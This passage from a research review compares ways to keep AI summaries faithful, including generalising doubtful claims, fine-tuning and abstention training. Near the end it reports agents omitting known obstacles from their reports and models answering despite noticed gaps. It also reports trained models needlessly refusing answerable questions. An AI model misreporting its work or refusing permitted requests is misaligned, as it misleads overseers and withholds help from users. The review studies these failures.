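The treatments also have different effects when the checker is wrong. Suppose the article gives the date in a photo caption that the checker missed. Deleting the claim then removes the whole fact from the summary, while generalising it removes only the day. Flagging it makes someone check a date that was right. But saying that the article doesn't give the day adds a false, unsupported claim to a summary that had none. A summariser should therefore require more confidence in the checker's result before reporting a gap than before generalising a claim.

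A summariser can generalise an unsupported claim only if the source supports a broader version. "The buses will stop running" can become "The work will affect buses", but the article doesn't cover the effects of lead, so the summariser can only delete or flag "Lead is poisonous". Flags are more useful to readers who have the source and time to look at it, such as the clinicians who used CARE, than to a resident reading on a phone.

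### Selective Abstraction

Goren and colleagues built a method around generalising, which they call Selective Abstraction. A language model edits its own answer in four steps:

1. It answers the request as usual.
2. It splits the answer into claims, each with one piece of information about one person or thing.
3. It states its confidence in each claim. For every claim below a threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions, ending with nothing at all, and rates its confidence in each. The method picks the most specific version that passes the threshold.
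4. It turns the chosen versions back into continuous text.

Suppose the threshold is 85%, and the model is 60% confident that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, 75% confident of July 1897 and 90% confident of 1897. The edited text would give only the year.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a general claim keeps. They count how many people or things the claim would fit:

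information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind)

The public database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Under a formula that measures how far a fact narrows down the possibilities, "born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. The formula doesn't measure how much a reader needs the fact.

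The tests used 183 biography requests from the FactScore dataset and 76 questions on 38 subjects from the LongFact dataset. A language-model agent checked the claims against Wikipedia. For each model, the researchers plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information retained at every threshold, then measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with deletion.

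| Model | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% |

Generalising doubtful claims beat deleting them every time. A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions, came much closer to Selective Abstraction than deletion did. Selective Abstraction improved on this simpler method by 7% to 8% on average, but did very slightly worse with gpt-oss-120b on biographies. A developer could probably get much of the benefit from the simpler method.

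GPT-5.2 has the largest percentage in the table partly because it made few errors to begin with. Three language-model judges also compared 100 edited answers with the originals for overall usefulness. By majority vote, the edited version won 58 comparisons and lost 21, but for GPT-5.2 it won only 3 of 20 and lost 12. In many of those losses, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail.

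High thresholds can also remove most of the information. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims were wrong. A threshold of 75% reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. The false claim that Cukor died in 1993, ten years too late, remained, presumably because the model was confident of it. At a threshold of 98%, the biography included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." This version had 17% of its claims wrong and kept 18% of the information.

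These models wrote from memory, so the results may not apply to summaries. A summariser could use a checker's support scores instead of the model's confidence. Goren and colleagues say that summarisation would need its own measures of error and information.

### How many claims generalising can save

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to what a summariser needs, because it scores each claim against the available evidence. The method can keep a claim, replace it with a single more general version, or delete it. They designed it for AI agents, whose output often goes to other software that may act on an unsupported date.

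GPT-5.4's answers to the 2,280 LongFact questions contained 11,705 claims. The researchers gave 1 point for a supported specific claim, 0.6 for a supported general one, 0 for a deleted one and −1 for an unsupported one. They chose the thresholds on labelled answers, accepting only settings for which they could be 95% confident that at most 10% of the remaining claims were unsupported. The table gives the average score per original claim. "Detail retained" also counts a general claim as 0.6.

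| Treatment | Claims left | Share supported | Detail retained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Refuse doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Generalise or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Generalise or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
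| Generalise or delete, perfect checker | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Refusing whole answers did worse than not editing them, and generalising did only slightly better than deleting. The figures imply that the calibrated system kept about 10,820 specific claims, almost the same number as deletion, and added about 260 general ones.

Even a perfect checker couldn't have added many more. Of the roughly 900 unsupported claims in the original answers, only about 250 had a general version that the evidence supported, so the other 650 had to be deleted. A longer series of versions, as in Selective Abstraction, might have saved some of them, though perhaps only by making them too vague to be useful.

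The value of those extra claims depends on how much harm errors do. If the two systems kept the same specific claims, about 245 of the 260 general ones were supported and about 16 were not. If the penalty for an unsupported claim were 9 points instead of 1, the 16 errors would cancel out the benefit of the supported claims.

Generalising too readily also loses supported detail. With fixed thresholds, the system generalised about 2,100 claims, and at least 1,200 of them had been supported as they stood. It scored barely better than the unedited answers.

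### When a general claim hides a gap

"Work will begin in March" reads as if the writer chose not to give the exact date. A resident who needs to move a car can't tell that the summariser removed it because it couldn't be confirmed.

An edit can also change what the remaining text implies. In one example from Goren and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90%, the edited version omits the first figure and the word "additional", leaving only the claim that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s. Most readers would take this as the total, although it is about a fortieth of what the original answer reported.

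Generalising a claim is safe only if the general version must be true whenever the original is. "Mill Street will close to cars" can safely become "A street in Eastmere will close to cars", but "Eastmere will close to cars" is a stronger claim than the original. Overgeneralised science summaries contain the same error. A summariser that prompts a model to "be less specific" should therefore check the new version against the source too.

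For high-stakes uses, Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when a system has made claims more general. A summary can do this by generalising a claim and flagging the missing detail, as in "Work will begin in March, but the article doesn't give the day." Adding a note to every edited claim would make the content hard to find, so it seems best to keep notes for details that the user asked for or would act on. The usefulness comparison doesn't show whether these notes are necessary, because the judges weren't asked whether a reader would notice what was missing.

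### Training summarisers on unfaithful summaries

Editing adds several steps to every summary, but training can make a model less likely to write unsupported claims. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise news articles and chat dialogues, and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words. About 43% of the resulting 111,897 training summaries had at least one marked span.

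In one dialogue, Robert agrees to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on the faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address". The researchers tried three ways of using the marked words to prevent such errors:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a marked word, training minimises log *p*.
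- Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − *p*) instead.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training differ in how they treat words that the model already avoids. As *p* approaches 0, log *p* falls without limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of those words. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), levels off at 0. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only when the marked words had a weight of 1% in training and could destroy the model's ability to write coherently at higher weights, while unlikelihood training still worked at 70%.

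When Llama 3.1 8B summarised dialogues, GPT-4o's average rating for consistency with the source rose from 4.58 out of 5 to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. GPT-4o had also marked the training data, so the models may partly have learned to match its ratings. Scores from AlignScore, a separate checker, also rose, from 0.900 to between 0.918 and 0.928. The study didn't measure omissions, so some of the improvement could come from summaries that contain less information.

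Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did measure completeness in *TrueBrief*. They made a faulty copy of each good summary by changing names and other details and adding unsupported information. They then trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In the table, faithfulness is the share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful, and completeness is GPT-4o's rating from 1 to 5.

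| Qwen2.5 model | Faithfulness before training | Trained on good summaries only | Trained on pairs | Completeness before training | Completeness, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

The models didn't become more faithful by leaving things out. But for the two larger models, training on faulty copies as well as good summaries worked no better than training on good summaries alone, so there is little reason to expect this method to help much larger models.

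The faulty copies also had to be realistic. The smallest model scored 0.77 with changed details and one altered sentence per summary. It scored 0.71 when at least half of each summary was altered, which was worse than with no faulty copies. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a model given very different texts learns to imitate the style of the better one instead of its faithfulness.

### Training models to abstain

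None of this teaches a model what to do when its source lacks the answer. To learn that, the model needs training examples in which abstaining is right. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made such examples from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They were training reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models with the scores.

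Each question came with ten passages. In some versions, one passage contained the answer. In others, the researchers removed that passage and everything else on its topic. Four language models answered every version, and a judge assessed the answers. When the evidence was missing, an abstention ranked above any answer. When it was present, an attempt ranked above an abstention, and a faithful answer above an unfaithful one. These rankings produced 1,220 pairs of responses. For example, when the passages don't give the accused's sentence, the reward model should score "The provided context is insufficient" above a confident "five years imprisonment".

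Before training, Ministral-8B preferred the right answer in 59.3% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the legal pairs raised this to only 61.9%, probably because of differences in length. Abstentions are short and answers are long, so a model can learn to prefer a certain length instead of checking the evidence. After the researchers rewrote the texts to have similar lengths, the score rose to 81.8%, and adding general pairs raised it to 84.9%.

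Some of this carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the original model almost always preferred "yes", and training raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%. Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether the reward models improve written answers, so they report no rate of needless refusals.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, by Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), does report one. Their method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, shows a model the same question with four sources in order. Applied to the question "How much will the county pay for the pipes?", the sources might be:

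1. a passage about the buses, which is no help
2. a passage saying that the county will pay half, without the total
3. the same passage plus the total of £400,000
4. all of this plus a sentence about the shops

The model should abstain on the first two and answer "£200,000" on the others. Training uses the score:

*s* = log(probability of starting the answer) − log(probability of abstaining)

It pushes *s* below zero for the first two sources and above zero for the third, and penalises a large drop from the third to the fourth. Another term discourages the model from abstaining on ordinary questions it can answer.

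The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions and compared four kinds of training. Token-level abstention uses the same four sources but treats them as separate examples. Question-level refusal teaches the model to decide whether it is sure before it answers.

| Training | Switches to answering at the right source | Answers unanswerable questions without support | Abstains on answerable questions |
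|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Question-level refusal | 41.2% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Token-level abstention | 78.1% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training | 80.7% | 9.5% | 23.4% |

All three methods that included insufficient sources greatly reduced unsupported answers, but they also made the model refuse nearly a quarter of the questions it had enough evidence to answer. With boundary training, the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 54.6% to 45.9%, so the model would have got many of the refused questions wrong. The experiment used one small model and a single training run, so the differences between the last two rows are too small to show that the ordered sources help.

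The training also teaches the model either to answer a question in full or to abstain. Given the second source, the model learns to abstain, although the most useful reply would be that the county will pay half but the source doesn't give the total.

### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

A model can notice that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary fact, including mathematical and medical ones. A judge read the models' reasoning to see whether they had noticed the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B noticed it in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%, and Qwen3-30B noticed it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. In most cases where the models noticed the gap, they made an assumption and answered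 anyway. OpenAI found a similar failure in tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, where agents left obstacles they knew about out of their reports.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If it isn't, the model has to stop and report that. They first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning. The outcome reward was 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and minus 1 for a needless abstention. The next table compares this method with a prompt that only told the models to check for missing information first.

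| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Needless abstentions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

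After training, both models acted on nearly every gap they detected. The average length of their responses to questions with missing information also fell, from more than 2,600 tokens to fewer than 350, because they stopped once they had found the problem.

For Qwen, however, the prompt achieved most of this with far fewer needless abstentions. Training raised abstention by another 6.6 percentage points on questions that lacked information, and by 4.1 points on questions that didn't. If fewer than about 38% of a system's requests lack information, most of these extra abstentions will be needless. A developer should therefore try a prompt first, especially since an instruction also worked well in Mohammadi's pilot study.

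Neither method helps when the model doesn't detect the gap, which still happened in 27% of Qwen's cases. In earlier fact-checking experiments described by Pavlíček and colleagues, Atanasova and colleagues removed information from the evidence and found that models detected some kinds of removal more readily than others. A developer who trains a summariser on missing paragraphs can't assume it will also detect a missing date or condition.
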